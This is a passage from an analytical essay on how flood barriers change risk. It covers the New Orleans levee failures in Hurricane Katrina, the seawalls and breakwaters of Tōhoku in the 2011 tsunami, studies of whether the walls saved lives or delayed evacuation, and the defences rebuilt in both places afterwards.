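The gates would also have been in the wrong place to stop much of the flood. About 80% of the water in the two basins that Sills and colleagues measured was in the eastern one, and it came mostly from Lake Borgne, on the seaward side of the gates. The lawsuit's critics have a better case in the centre, where a lower lake might have spared the canal walls. But the surge could have gone over the gates, and Corps officials, who were defending their own choice, told Congress's auditors a month after Katrina that the original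 plan would have made the flooding worse. The lake rose to about 11 feet beside the canals, below the tops of the finished higher walls, so the flooding there came from how the Corps designed the walls and not from the decision to do without gates.

There was a similar dispute over the canals. In the 1980s the Corps proposed smaller gates at the mouths of two of them, which would have kept lake water away from the weak ground. The local levee and drainage boards wanted floodwalls, and in 1992 Congress ordered the Corps to build them and pay 70% of the cost. In 2006 the Independent Levee Investigation Team blamed the local boards for blocking the better solution. Two of its leaders, J. David Rogers and Raymond Seed, later changed their minds. Rogers and colleagues point out that the Corps itself had recommended walls for the 17th Street Canal, and that its proposed gates had no pumps, so closing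 them in a storm would have trapped rain in the city. One of Rogers's co-authors belongs to Levees.org, a New Orleans campaign group, but Woolley and Shabman also found no sign that anyone at the time thought the walls were riskier than the gates.

### How much of the loss was a trade

Until Katrina, the barriers reduced flood damage, as expected of defences that trade frequent small losses for rare catastrophes. In 1969 Hurricane Camille raised the water in the eastern channels to within six inches of the level reached in Hurricane Betsy. The Corps estimated that the unfinished works prevented $100 million of damage, about as much as the whole project was then expected to cost.

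New Orleans is a doubtful example of Kates and colleagues' proposition that preventing small disasters makes societies more vulnerable to large ones. The part of the loss that fits best is the $10 billion of damage that Katrina would have done without breaches. The other $11 billion came from barriers that broke apart. Some of the $10 billion also came from water flowing over crests that were too low because of survey errors and sinking ground, so bad engineering accounts for more than half of the total. New Orleans is more like the example town with the leaky wall, which breaches in a flood it should have held.

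Repairing the leak might have been cheap. If deeper steel sheets would have prevented a quarter of the avoidable $11 billion, and a storm like Katrina comes once in 200 years, the sheets would have saved an average of about $14 million a year. That would repay the $100 million in about seven years, without counting any lives saved.

The damage from the failures depended on how much people had built behind the barriers. Parts of the Lakeview neighbourhood, next to the 17th Street breach, were under 8 to 10 feet of water, but the same breach would have destroyed very little before people built on the drained swamp. The Corps had expected 79% of the project's flood-protection benefits to come from new development like this. Yet the Independent Levee Investigation Team estimates that the Corps accepted 100 to 1,000 times the risk that is usual for American dams above similar populations.

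Building behind the levees also weakened the barriers. Engineers can usually raise an earth levee only by widening its base, and in most of the city houses stood right up to the foot of the levee. Taking that land would have met strong local opposition, so the Corps put I-walls on the existing levees instead. At the 17th Street breach, private plots ran up the landward slope to the crest. Sills and colleagues suggest that difficult access may be why the designers did so little testing at the foot, where the clay was weakest.

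## What the Tōhoku seawalls stopped, and whether they cost lives

Much of the damage in New Orleans came from walls that broke at water levels they should have withstood. The Japanese walls mostly failed because the 2011 tsunami was higher than they were, in many towns by five or ten metres. Tōhoku is therefore a better case for studying how a barrier affects the people behind it when an event far exceeds its design level.

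### Building for the last wave

The Sanriku coast runs north from Sendai and is lined with narrow, V-shaped bays, whose sides squeeze an incoming tsunami and make the water rise. No large tsunami had hit the open plain around Sendai since 1611, but three had hit Sanriku between 1896 and 1960.

On the evening of 15 June 1896 an earthquake shook the coast so gently that nobody fled. The sea then ran up the slopes to 38 metres above its normal level and killed about 22,000 people. In March 1933 a much stronger shock woke people before dawn, and many climbed to high ground. About 3,000 died, although the water reached 29 metres in places. The tsunami of May 1960 came from Chile, so nobody in Japan felt an earthquake, and the weather agency gave no warning. Its waves were only 3 to 6 metres high but killed 142 people in Japan.

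After 1933 a government council proposed ten measures, including moving houses uphill, planting forests and building seawalls. Coastal dykes were so expensive that only five places got them. After 1960 the booming economy could pay for concrete. Koshimura and Shuto (2015), in *Response to the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami disaster*, say that engineers based the new walls on the 1960 waves. Much of the coast therefore prepared for the smallest of its three tsunamis.

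Small tsunamis account for very little of the death toll. The four disasters of 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011 killed about 43,600 people, and the 1960 waves killed 0.3% of those. If a wall prevented every death in a tsunami like that of 1960 and did nothing in larger ones, it would do more harm than good if it made the larger ones more than about 0.3% deadlier. For the river towns in Germany, the equivalent margin for property damage was often several hundred per cent. Four events are a short record, and 1960 was unusual because nobody had any warning. Still, stopping small waves is hardly enough to justify a tsunami wall, which also has to do some good when the water comes over the top.

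Tarō, a fishing town in Iwate prefecture, set out to build a higher seawall than most. Matanle, Littler and Slay (2019) give its history in *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change*. The 1896 tsunami, 14.6 metres high there, killed 1,867 people, 83% of the town. The 1933 tsunami, 10.1 metres high, killed almost a third of the 2,773 residents and destroyed 500 of the 559 buildings. The next year the townspeople began a wall 10 metres high. Its designers considered only the 1933 wave, even though the 1896 wave was more than four metres higher and many people must still have remembered it.

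Tarō's early walls were meant to steer a tsunami past the town on either side. They were complete by 1958, and the town added more in the 1970s to make room for a growing population (Suppasri, Shuto and colleagues, 2013, *Lessons Learned from the 2011 Great East Japan Tsunami*). By 1978 it had 2.4 kilometres of wall in the shape of an X. Four tsunamis reached Tarō between 1934 and 2011 and did little damage, so people assumed that the walls were good enough. In 2003 the town office published a declaration that presented the walls as a symbol of the town's defiance.

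Further south, Kamaishi's main defence was a pair of breakwaters, 990 and 670 metres long, across the mouth of the bay in water up to 63 metres deep, with a 300-metre gap for ships. Construction lasted from 1978 to 2009 and cost 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion). Engineers designed the breakwaters for a 5.6-metre tsunami, and their concrete blocks rose 6 metres above the sea. Breakwaters like these limit how fast water can enter a bay, so the level inside rises later and less. The nearby city of Ōfunato had finished a smaller pair in 1967, and they protected it from a tsunami the following year.

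There were reasons to expect something larger. A tsunami in the year 869 had left deposits far inland on the Sendai plain, and geologists thought that such events came every 800 to 1,100 years. Official forecasts focused on earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 to 8 off Miyagi prefecture and gave them a 99% chance of occurring within 30 years. In 1993 an 11-metre tsunami devastated the southern end of Hokkaido's Okushiri island, where the walls were 4.5 metres high. Four years later the government advised coastal towns to combine walls with land-use planning and evacuation, but it did not raise the existing walls.

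### Eleven March

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Within three minutes the Japan Meteorological Agency had estimated its magnitude at 7.9. The true figure was 9.0, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. From the low estimate, the agency forecast a tsunami of 3 metres for Iwate and 6 metres for Miyagi. After offshore instruments recorded the wave, it raised the forecasts to 6 metres for Iwate and more than 10 metres for Miyagi. The forecast for Iwate did not pass 10 metres until 44 minutes after the earthquake, when the sea was already in the streets of Kamaishi. In several communities a power cut had also silenced the loudspeakers.

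Suppasri and colleagues, Matanle and colleagues, and Koshimura and Shuto describe what happened at the main defences:

| Place | Barrier | Height of barrier (m) | Height of water (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudai | river gate | 15.5 | 17 | gate held; water stopped a few hundred metres beyond it |
| Tarō | seawalls | about 10 | 15.75 | one wall collapsed; 166 people died |
| Minami-Sanriku | seawalls and gates | 4.6 | over 15 | water destroyed 95% of the town; about 1,000 people died |
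| Kamaishi | breakwater | 6 | 10.8 just outside it | about 70% of the blocks failed; water in the city came later and lower |

In the three worst-hit prefectures the tsunami damaged or destroyed about 190 of 300 kilometres of seawall. Most of these walls were built for high tides and typhoons. Suppasri and colleagues report that walls generally suffered little damage where less than a metre of water flowed over them, and failed completely where the overflow was more than 3 or 4 metres deep. Builders had covered the front, top and back of the walls with concrete but had not protected the ground at the foot of the landward side. Water falling over the crest dug that ground away, as it did behind the I-walls in New Orleans. Elsewhere the water pressure pushed whole sections over. At Yamada it moved 50 metres of wall whose blocks were weakly connected to their foundations and to each other.

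At Tarō the older wall survived, but so much water went over it that the buildings behind were wrecked. The newer eastern wall collapsed. Suppasri and colleagues blame poor maintenance, soft ground beside a river, and the X shape of the walls, which funnelled the water towards the middle. If they are right about the shape, the walls the town added to make room for growth spoiled the original design, which was supposed to send the water past the town. The collapse may also have released a surge, as a failing dam does.

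People who defend the seawalls like to cite Fudai's gate, which stood inland at the mouth of a river valley. The village behind it lost nobody, or one person by another account. But the water flowing over the gate was only 1.5 metres deep, compared with more than 5 metres at Tarō. The flow over a crest rises roughly with the depth of water to the power of 1.5, so each metre of Tarō's wall probably passed between six and seven times as much water per second as each metre of Fudai's gate. The gate was well built, but it was also overtopped much less because its planners had chosen to make it 15.5 metres high. Minami-Sanriku had built barriers after the 1960 tsunami and held evacuation drills every year, and the water went more than 10 metres over its barriers.

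The Kamaishi breakwater is harder to judge. Its blocks gave way slowly as fast currents in the 30-centimetre gaps between them washed out the rock underneath, though critics described it as having crumbled on impact. Japan's Port and Airport Research Institute simulated the tsunami with and without the breakwater. In the simulation, the breakwater lowered the water at the shore from 13.7 to 8.0 metres and the height it reached on land from 20.2 to 10.0 metres. It also delayed the flooding by six or eight minutes, depending on who reports the result. The case without a breakwater is only simulated, but the model used the wave height measured by an offshore GPS station, and there is little doubt that the breakwater reduced and delayed the flooding.

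The breakwater did little for the lowest streets. Koshimura and Shuto show that houses were very likely to be lost once the water around them was more than 2 metres deep, and that water 6 metres deep swept almost everything away. A house 3 metres above sea level would have stood in about 5 metres of water with the breakwater and nearly 11 without it, and probably would not have survived either depth. A house at 7 metres would have stood in about one metre of water instead of nearly 7. The breakwater therefore saved a band of houses further up the slope, and anyone still in them. About 1,250 people still died in the city.

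The earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, leaving it to run on emergency diesel generators. A tsunami about 14 metres high then disabled the generators, and reactors 1 to 4 lost all their instruments and controls. Explosions followed, and *Respiratory Infections Following Earthquake-Induced Tsunamis* reports that almost 150,000 people had to leave the surrounding area. Engineers call the loss of several defences to a single fault or event a common-cause failure. Spare generators protect well against mechanical faults, which are unlikely to strike all of them at once, but poorly against seawater if it can reach them all.

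### Did fewer people die behind walls?

Some engineers think the public drew the wrong conclusion from pictures of broken concrete. Meguro (2017), in *Misunderstood lessons from the 2011 Great East-Japan Earthquake Tsunami disaster*, points out that 97% of the roughly 620,000 people in the flooded area survived. In Tarō, the share of residents killed fell from 83% in 1896 to 32.5% in 1933 and 3.9% in 2011. He takes these figures as proof that the preparations worked.

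Tarō's tsunami defences probably saved lives, but the figures cannot show that the seawalls were responsible. The 1896 tsunami came without a noticeable earthquake, and the 1933 one came at night. By 2011 the coast had a warning system, loudspeakers, drills and marked escape routes, and the earthquake came on a Friday afternoon. More of Tarō's buildings also stood on higher ground inland. The town's figures suggest that evacuation mattered more than the walls. In 1933 about 1.8 people died for each building destroyed. In 2011 the tsunami demolished 979 buildings and killed 166 people, or 0.17 for each building. Smaller households explain some of the drop. Most of it must be because people had left houses that the wall did not save, although the wall may have given them a little more time.

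Researchers have to compare many places to separate the effect of the walls from other factors. Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests*, collected records for the coastal municipalities of Iwate and Miyagi in the tsunamis of 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011, with finer detail for 2011. They calculated the share of residents who died or went missing and the share of homes destroyed in each place. They then tried to predict these shares from the height of the tsunami, the area flooded, the heights of the highest and lowest seawalls, the area of coastal forest, the year and several other variables.

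A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted destruction best. Each tree sorts the cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tsunami was higher than 8 metres, and the researchers grow each tree on a random sample of the data so that the trees make different mistakes. When they tested the forest on cases they had held back, its predictions of the share of homes destroyed were wrong by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 23.6 for guessing the mean. For deaths, the average error was 5.5 points, compared with 8.8. That is a weak result, since the median death rate was only about 1%.

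A forest of trees has no single coefficient for walls, so Nateghi and colleagues drew partial-dependence plots. For a wall of height h, the plot shows

F(h) = (1/N) Σ f(h, xᵢ)

where f is the fitted model, N is the number of cases and xᵢ stands for everything about case i except its wall. In practice they pretended that every municipality in the data had a 5-metre wall, let the model predict the destruction in each, and averaged the answers. Then they did the same for 6 metres, 7 metres and so on.

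Predicted destruction peaked at a wall height of about 5 metres and fell for higher walls. The curve for deaths had a similar shape but a smaller peak at 5 metres. Nateghi and colleagues conclude that walls higher than 5 metres generally protected people and homes, that lower ones seem to have encouraged building in dangerous places, and that their data can end the debate.

A partial-dependence plot is a good way to see what a model has learned, but it doesn't show whether a wall caused the difference in deaths. Suppose the towns that built the highest walls also remembered the 1896 and 1933 tsunamis best and held the most serious evacuation drills. The data contain no measure of drills, so the lives they saved would appear in the plot as an effect of the walls. The averaging also produces combinations that never existed, such as an 1896 village with a 10-metre seawall, for which the model's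 predictions are guesses.

The most awkward problem is that, apart from six cases in 1960, no municipality in the data had a seawall before 2011. Comparing places with and without walls is therefore almost the same as comparing 2011 with the past, and "year" was one of the most important variables in the model. The comparison between high and low walls within 2011 is more trustworthy, though it depends on fewer cases. But towns that built for the 1960 waves would be expected to have walls of around 5 metres, and some of them, such as Minami-Sanriku, were then hit by a wave three times as high.

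At least one feature of the model biases its results against the walls. The model includes the flooded area and the height the water reached, and the plots hold both constant, even though keeping water out of part of a town is one of the main things a wall does. If a wall halves the flooded area, the model attributes the benefit to the smaller flood. Nateghi also said in a Purdue University interview (Venere 2016) that the findings depend on the infrastructure, the shape of the land and the size of the tsunami.

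### The study that found no protection

Aldrich and Sawada (2015) reached a different answer in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*. They compared 133 municipalities on the Pacific side of Tōhoku, where the death rate in 2011 ranged from zero to about 10%. They found that the rate depended strongly on the height of the tsunami, the strength of ties among residents (social capital), and local support for the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the post-war period. According to The Japan Times' *Community bonds, not seawalls, key to minimizing deaths* (2014), a working draft of the paper reported no evidence that the existing seawalls had prevented any deaths.

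The teams disagree partly because they divided the deaths by different populations. Nateghi and colleagues used the whole population of a municipality, because records from the older tsunamis do not include how many people lived in the flooded area. They report that Aldrich and Sawada counted only people in the flooded area. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 without a wall, a tsunami floods the homes of 5,000 people and kills 250 of them. With a wall, it floods the homes of 2,000 and kills 100. The wall saves 150 lives and cuts deaths from 2.5% to 1% of the whole town, but deaths are 5% of the people in the flooded area in both cases, so by that measure the wall appears to have no effect.

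The flooded-area rate has the advantage of excluding people who live far inland, who make a big city's death rate look low whatever its defences. The choice of rate changes which town ranks worst in 2011. Rikuzentakata had the highest death rate among people in the flooded area (12.8%), while Onagawa had the highest as a share of all residents (9.5%). Both rates are valid, but only the whole-town rate can reflect a wall's success in keeping people dry.

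The two studies also tested for different patterns. If 5-metre walls did harm or nothing and 10-metre walls helped, an analysis that looks for one steady effect per metre of wall could easily find none. Aldrich and Sawada studied only one tsunami, so they avoided the problem of comparing 2011 with 1896, but nearly every wall in their data had just been hit by a wave it was not built for. Because wave height varied so much among their 133 municipalities, their failure to find an effect is not very strong evidence that there was none.

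Their positive finding has held up, but for a narrower group. Ye and Aldrich (2019) repeated the analysis for neighbourhoods and found that social ties went with lower death rates only among people over 65. That makes sense, because younger people can usually run without help. About 65% of the victims whose cause of death was known a month after the disaster were 60 or older, so the finding still covers a large part of the toll. Close ties can also raise mortality. A later community-level analysis, which PreventionWeb summarises, linked higher mortality to the share of three-generation households, perhaps partly because people went home for a grandparent. Under a local maxim, *tsunami tendenko*, people should run at once and not wait for anybody, because whole families had died looking for each other in 1896 and 1933.

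Seawalls and neighbours could both have helped people survive, the walls by lowering the water and the neighbours by carrying people uphill.

### Waiting behind the wall

Itō Satoshi, who owned a hotel in Tarō, filmed the tsunami from an upper floor. He remembered people standing around behind the wall, unable to see the sea, while he shouted at them to run. He thought the areas just behind the walls had the most deaths. Matanle and colleagues take this as a sign that the walls gave a false sense of security, but many deaths would be likely there anyway because those areas were nearest the water.

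Troncoso Parady, Tran and Gilmour (2018), in *Effect of seawalls on tsunami evacuation departure*, used a government survey of survivors in Iwate and Miyagi to test whether seawalls delayed evacuation. They recorded when each person left and whether the nearest seawall was, at that moment, higher than the forecast tsunami. People near such a wall were 30% less likely to leave promptly than people with a lower wall or none.

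The study used a Cox model, which estimates, at each moment, the rate at which the remaining people are leaving. If the 30% is a reduction in that rate, the share of people still there behind a wall at any time is the share that would have remained without one, raised to the power of 0.7. If half the people without a wall had left after ten minutes, 38% of those with one would have left. If 90% would have left without a wall before the water arrived, only 80% would leave with one, so twice as many people would still be in the way.

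To avoid increasing deaths in that case, the wall would have to at least halve the danger to each person who stayed. A wall that the sea barely overtops might do that, but one under 10 metres of water would not. Delaying the water would also help. In one Kamaishi simulation, the flooding began after 36 minutes instead of 28. If people leave at a steady rate, as many would leave in 36 minutes at 70% of the normal rate as in about 25 minutes at the full rate, so the extra time would make up for most of the slower evacuation.

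That calculation applies a result about seawalls to Kamaishi's breakwater, the deepest in the world, and some evidence suggests that people there did not delay evacuating. In a questionnaire that Suppasri and colleagues cite, 90% of respondents in Kamaishi said that they had evacuated quickly, compared with 60% in Natori, on the plain near Sendai, where people had much less experience of tsunamis. Of Kamaishi's 2,926 primary and junior high school pupils, 2,921 survived. Toshitaka Katada, who taught their disaster drills, had told them not to trust official damage estimates.

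Only survivors answered the survey, which could distort the 30% in either direction. If waiting behind a wall was especially deadly, the survey misses many of the people who waited, and the true delay was longer. But if the walls made waiting less deadly, more late leavers survived behind them than in towns without walls, which would make people behind walls look slower to leave than they were.

The low forecast was also partly to blame. In the blog post *Of earthquakes, tsunamis and seawalls*, Troncoso Parady and his co-authors say that staying put might be rational for someone certain that the forecast was right. A family behind a 10-metre wall, told to expect a 3-metre tsunami, had a reason to stay. If the agency had forecast more than 10 metres at the start, Tarō's wall would not have counted as effective. Some residents may also have grown used to alarms, since a tsunami from Chile the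 year before had been much smaller than forecast. The 30% therefore measures the combined effect of a high wall and a low forecast, and it probably overstates the effect the same wall would have under a good warning system.

Maps seem to have had a similar effect to walls. Kamaishi had sent every household a map of the expected flood zone. Meguro reports that about twice as many of the dead had lived in areas the map marked as relatively safe as in the high-risk areas. We cannot tell how much the map misled them without knowing how many people lived in each. A week before the tsunami, a drill in one district of the city had used a two-storey centre outside the expected flood zone as the meeting point, because old people could reach it easily. About 200 people went there on 11 March, and 25 are known to have survived.

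Deaths among people closing seawall gates are easier to count. Seawalls need gates where roads or rivers pass through, and somebody has to close them. More than 70 of the 254 firefighters lost in the three prefectures died doing this. The government has since planned remote controls for the gates.

### Whether the walls drew people to the shore

Researchers have compared building on protected and unprotected land for American levees, but no study on that scale seems to exist for the Japanese seawalls. Nateghi and colleagues suggest that low walls encouraged building in vulnerable places. Their data don't record where people built, so they infer this from the higher destruction where walls were around 5 metres high. In Tohoku University's release, *Seawalls and forests show mixed effectiveness at reducing deaths and damage*, team member Seth Guikema attributes the extra destruction to the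 walls attracting building, and his colleague Jeremy Bricker thinks it unlikely that the walls directly hampered evacuation. According to the release, walls of any size lowered the death rate, which goes further than the paper, where low walls did not appear protective.

Guikema and Bricker then worked with Tom Logan to study the mechanism directly. In *Hard-adaptive measures can increase vulnerability to storm surge and tsunami hazards* (2018), they linked a computer model of tsunamis to a model of how land use changes. An analyst would ordinarily add a wall to the tsunami model, find that less land floods, and report the saving. In the linked model, the smaller flood zone also changes where people choose to build, and a later tsunami strikes the town that results. Walls could then leave the community worse off than before, while greater awareness of the hazard reduced its losses. In a 2018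 blog post, *Neglecting future urban development and changing risks can lead to maladaptation*, Logan argued that risk assessments can be badly wrong if they leave out this feedback.

That is a fair criticism of assessments that hold the town fixed. But the model is not evidence of how far Japanese towns behaved this way, because Logan and colleagues built the response of builders into it, as Di Baldassarre and his co-authors did with flood memory. A simulation in which people keep filling the land behind a wall also fits badly with recent decades in Sanriku, where Tarō's population has more than halved since the 1960s.

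Events earlier in the century fit the model more closely. Tarō did grow behind its first walls and then built new ones around the extra land. The village of Tōni-Hongō, near Kamaishi, moved to a site 20 metres above the sea after the 1933 tsunami. It escaped the 1960 waves, and afterwards many families built on the low ground again. The 2011 tsunami destroyed the lower houses but not the ones on the hill. Suppasri and colleagues attribute the move downhill to a growing population. Newcomers had also settled on Tarō's waterfront after 1896, although it had no wall, and many of them died in 1933. Fishing families want to live near their boats, and flat land is scarce between the mountains and the sea.

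The evidence that walls delayed evacuation is stronger than the evidence that they attracted building. The delay was measured directly, from people who were there, though only for high walls under a forecast that was far too low. This does not show that the high walls killed more people than they saved. The delay should have been longest behind them, because a 10-metre wall looked safe against a 3-metre forecast, while a 5-metre wall in Miyagi did not look safe against a 6-metre one. Yet in Nateghi's data, high walls were associated with fewer deaths. If that pattern is real, the lower and slower water behind high walls, or the drills that tended to go with them, saved more lives than were lost to the delay.

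The case against the low walls is that they cost money, stopped the kind of wave that kills few people, and did almost nothing against the 2011 tsunami. More people may also have built by the sea because of the walls, but nobody seems to have measured that.

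## What was rebuilt to survive being overtopped

In New Orleans and in Tōhoku, water pouring over the top of a wall often dug out the ground behind it until the wall fell. A taller wall makes this rarer but no less destructive. To prepare for a flood beyond the design level, engineers can build a barrier that stays up while water flows over it, and keep a second barrier behind the first. Governments can also plan evacuations and limit building on the lowest land. Louisiana and Japan each did some of this after their disasters.

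### Spilling over and breaking

Suppose a levee 5 kilometres long protects 50 square kilometres of land that lies, on average, 1.5 metres below the lake's normal level. A storm raises the lake 30 centimetres above the crest for three hours. By a standard formula for flow over a crest, each metre of levee lets in about 1.7 × 0.3^1.5, or 0.28, cubic metres a second. Over the whole levee, that comes to 15 million cubic metres in three hours, enough to cover the land to an average depth of 30 centimetres. The flow stops when the lake drops below the crest, and pumps that move 200 cubic metres a second could clear the water in less than a day.

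Now suppose the lake never reaches the crest, but the levee breaks, and water 3 metres deep runs through a gap 100 metres wide. The gap lets in about 880 cubic metres a second. After three hours it has let in less water than the overtopping did. But the bottom of the gap is below the lake's normal level, so water keeps coming after the storm has passed, until the levels inside and outside are equal. By then 75 million cubic metres have entered, five times as much as in the first case, and the average depth is 1.5 metres. The pumps cannot keep up until somebody closes the gap.

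In the example town, the large flood destroyed 60% of the property without a wall and 90% when a breached wall held the water in. If the wall stays up and lets through only enough water to destroy 20%, the loss is 200g, where g is again the factor by which property behind the wall has grown. The loss without a wall was 600, so the worst loss rises only if the property more than triples. A wall like this can lower both the ordinary losses and the worst loss.

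Some floods will still submerge the wall completely. If one in ten large floods does this and destroys 90% of the property, each of those floods costs 900g. They happen once every 1,000 years on average, yet they account for a third of the town's remaining average loss.

### New Orleans behind a new outer line

The rebuilt New Orleans system cost $14.6 billion and has about 350 miles of levees and floodwalls in five parishes (Frank, 2025, *Shrinking post-Katrina levees need $1B in upgrades*). The Corps modelled 152 storm tracks to design it, according to *The Greater New Orleans Hurricane and Storm Damage Risk Reduction System* (Autin, 2025), a briefing by the Corps's district commander. T-walls on piles replaced many of the I-walls.

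The Corps also moved the outer defence away from the houses. Most of the water in the eastern basin had come from Lake Borgne, so a 1.8-mile barrier now crosses the shipping channels on that side, about 8 miles from the city centre. Its gates are 26 feet high, and the floodwalls next to it are 32 feet, twice the height of the old ones. In some places a concrete splash pad 20 feet wide covers the ground behind the wall.

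Gates now close the mouths of the three drainage canals during a storm, and pumps beside them move the city's rainwater into the lake. The Corps left the old canal walls standing as a second line of defence, and they have to hold back only rainwater when the gates are shut.

The new system is designed for a 100-year storm. The old project was supposed to withstand a 200-year storm, and in 2014 The Lens, a New Orleans news site, pointed out that Congress had ordered less protection after Katrina than it had fifty years earlier. The old system gave less protection than its 200-year standard suggests, because its crests were too low and its storm data were out of date. Congress chose the 100-year standard because the area had to meet it to qualify for federal flood insurance again. How much risk residents would accept had little to do with the choice. Frank quotes Ryan Foster, an engineer at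 the regional flood authority, who says that the Bush administration balked at the price of 200-year protection.

At that standard, there is about a 46% chance of at least one storm surge above the design level between 2011 and 2073, even if the Corps keeps every levee at full height. How the levees hold up when overtopped therefore matters a great deal.

The best-known forecast of the system's benefits doesn't answer that question. In 2009 the task force that had investigated the failures predicted that the finished system would cut the probability of deaths from flooding by 97% and direct property damage by 93%, compared with Katrina. The forecast assumes that the pumps run at half their capacity or better, according to ENR's *Katrina Disaster, Risk Study Ends Monumental Work*, a construction trade magazine report. A 93% cut would reduce the $21 billion of direct damage in 2005 to about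 $1.5 billion.

These percentages seem to describe a storm of about the design size, in which the barriers keep out the surge and only rain collects inside. They are little guide to a storm that overtops the barriers. Ed Link, who directed the task force, also said the forecast depended on the system performing as well as the model assumed.

### Two hurricanes and a city that did not grow

In 2012 Hurricane Isaac flooded parts of St Charles Parish, upriver and outside the new system. Residents almost immediately asked for their own levees, and work on them is under way. In *Reflections on Katrina*, the geographer Colten (2025) sees the old cycle of flood, levee and settlement starting again. But some of the new levee will protect existing houses, and Pinter thinks levees make sense in that case. The levee would repeat what happened in New Orleans East only if the parish also lets builders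 fill the empty land behind it.

The barriers held in Hurricane Ida in 2021, and officials celebrated. Colten argues that Ida only brushed the city and did not fundamentally test the system's design or construction. No storm since 2011 seems to have tested the new walls with deep water running over them for hours.

Ida did test the escape plan, which failed. About 100,000 people had stayed inside the levees during Katrina, many because they had no car. A local organisation, Evacuteer, later helped set up a scheme for buses to collect residents from marked points and take them out. Ida approached too fast for the managers to start it. Colten credits the storm's path, more than the plan, with sparing the people the plan was meant to help. Fast storms are not rare on the Gulf coast, so this is a serious weakness.

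Land use changed little, although planners had asked for fewer people to live on the lowest ground. The city refused to give up land as open space for storing floodwater. The state's Road Home programme offered owners of damaged houses money to rebuild or move, and more than 90% of those who took it rebuilt on the same plot.

The new walls have not drawn more people to New Orleans. The city has about 365,000 residents, around 20% fewer than before Katrina by Colten's estimate, and Frank reports that it has not grown since 2012, soon after the Corps finished most of the system. Some growth may have gone to the suburbs, and a smaller population can still own more valuable property. Even so, this counts against the idea that a better levee automatically fills the land behind it.

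If the system fails in Jefferson Parish, much of the property loss will fall on the national flood insurance programme instead of on flooded families, because 74% of homes there have federal flood cover, compared with less than 4% nationally. Vinnakota and Ziff found that households near new levees tend to drop their policies, but most in Jefferson have kept theirs.

A storm like Katrina would almost certainly cause far smaller losses now. In a storm well beyond the 100-year level, the new walls are more likely to stay standing than the old ones were, but the city still sits in a bowl, and its plan for evacuating people without cars has already failed once. The city still trades frequent small losses for rare large ones, but the large losses now come from rarer storms, and the trade is probably better than before.

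### Sinking walls, rusting pumps

Those terms depend on maintenance. The levees compress the soft soil beneath them, the land around them is sinking, and the sea is rising. A Corps evaluation in 2021 found that the system would start to drop below the 100-year standard by 2073 without raising 50 miles of levee, replacing a mile of floodwall and adding another 2.2 miles. That work would cost $1.1 billion, which the laws that funded construction did not cover.

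So far the work is mostly design. In April 2025 the Corps and the flood authority agreed to spend $4.6 million designing the improvements. A second agreement, in May 2026, covers the west bank of the Mississippi, where about 257,000 people live behind the levees. Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *USACE, CPRA Sign Design Agreement for West Bank and Vicinity* (2026) lists a federal share of 65% and a first construction contract expected in 2029.

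Frank reports that under current federal policy, an area that fell below the standard would become ineligible for federal flood insurance. The usual penalty when a levee loses its accreditation is milder. The land goes back on the flood map, and many owners with mortgages must buy flood insurance. Either way, a small loss of height would bring a large bill for hundreds of thousands of owners at once. The region therefore has a strong reason to keep the levees at the 100-year level but little reason to raise them above it.

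The machinery has aged faster than the earthworks. Engineers found corrosion in the big lakefront pumps, and The Lens reported in August 2025 that there was probably more on the buried steel under some floodwalls, because the Corps had put a protective coating on only a fraction of it. This corrosion is a possible common-cause failure, since the same salty water and missing coating affect many parts at once. The pumps matter more than they did in 2005 because rain in those canals has no other way out once the gates are shut. All 17 pumps are working again after long repairs, according to *Corps*, a report in the Louisiana newspaper St. Mary Now.

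According to another item in The Lens, maintaining the system costs $34 million a year, which the responsible agency cannot afford. The $1.1 billion of improvements, spread over fifty years, adds $22 million a year, for a total of $56 million. If neglect raised the yearly chance of another $21 billion flood from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, the average loss would rise by $105 million a year, almost twice that total. But the effects of neglect are hard to see in a quiet year.

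Oversight has also weakened. Grist reports that the Trump administration has cut money for levee inspections and important resilience projects, and that Louisiana is making similar cuts. Sandy Rosenthal, the founder of Levees.org, told Frank that confidence in the system had returned, but she told Grist that she was worried for the first time since it was completed.

The marsh between Lake Pontchartrain and the Gulf of Mexico slows storm surge before it reaches the levees, but the marsh is disappearing quickly. Insurance Journal's *Louisiana Plans $1.1B Investment in New Orleans Land Bridge Restoration* (2026) describes a plan to rebuild it that could start in 2027 with a $101 million project.

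### Two levels of tsunami

After 2011 the Japanese government divided tsunamis into two levels. A level 1 tsunami comes once every several decades to a century or so, and the seawall should keep it out altogether. A level 2 tsunami is the largest that scientists think possible, and comes once in several hundred years or more. The government accepts that a tsunami this size will go over the wall, and relies on evacuation and land use to keep people alive. Engineers also try to make the walls fail slowly, with wide bases and protection for the ground on the landward side, so that people have more time to escape even when the wall cannot keep the water out.

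The new walls in Tarō rise to 14.7 metres, according to International Business Times Australia. That is just above the height of the 1896 wave and about a metre below that of the 2011 wave. If the 2011 tsunami came again and reached the same height, about 1 metre of water would flow over the highest sections, compared with 5.75 metres over the old wall. About a thirteenth as much water would flow over each metre of the wall's length per second. Suppasri and colleagues found that walls in 2011 generally suffered little damage when the overflow was less than a metre deep, so Tarō's might survive. A bigger tsunami is possible, and the lower sections would do worse.

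Reports of the total length vary with their date and with what they count. Taipei Times (2018) gives 395 kilometres of new walls for 1.35 trillion yen ($12.65 billion), or 3.4 billion yen ($32 million) per kilometre. The full plan is for about 430 kilometres. The 1.35 trillion yen is only about 4% of the 31.5 trillion yen that the government budgeted for reconstruction over the decade, according to Nateghi and colleagues.

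### Walls in front of emptier towns

Most of Japan's protection against a level 2 tsunami comes from moving people. Some towns banned building on the flat land nearest the sea. Rikuzentakata raised its ground by several metres before rebuilding. UC Davis' *Large-Scale Managed Retreat and Structural Protection following the 2011 Japan Tsunami* reports about 145,000 homes under construction outside the tsunami hazard zone, possibly the largest retreat from a disaster area in recent history. In New Orleans, nine out of ten owners who took rebuilding money stayed where they were.

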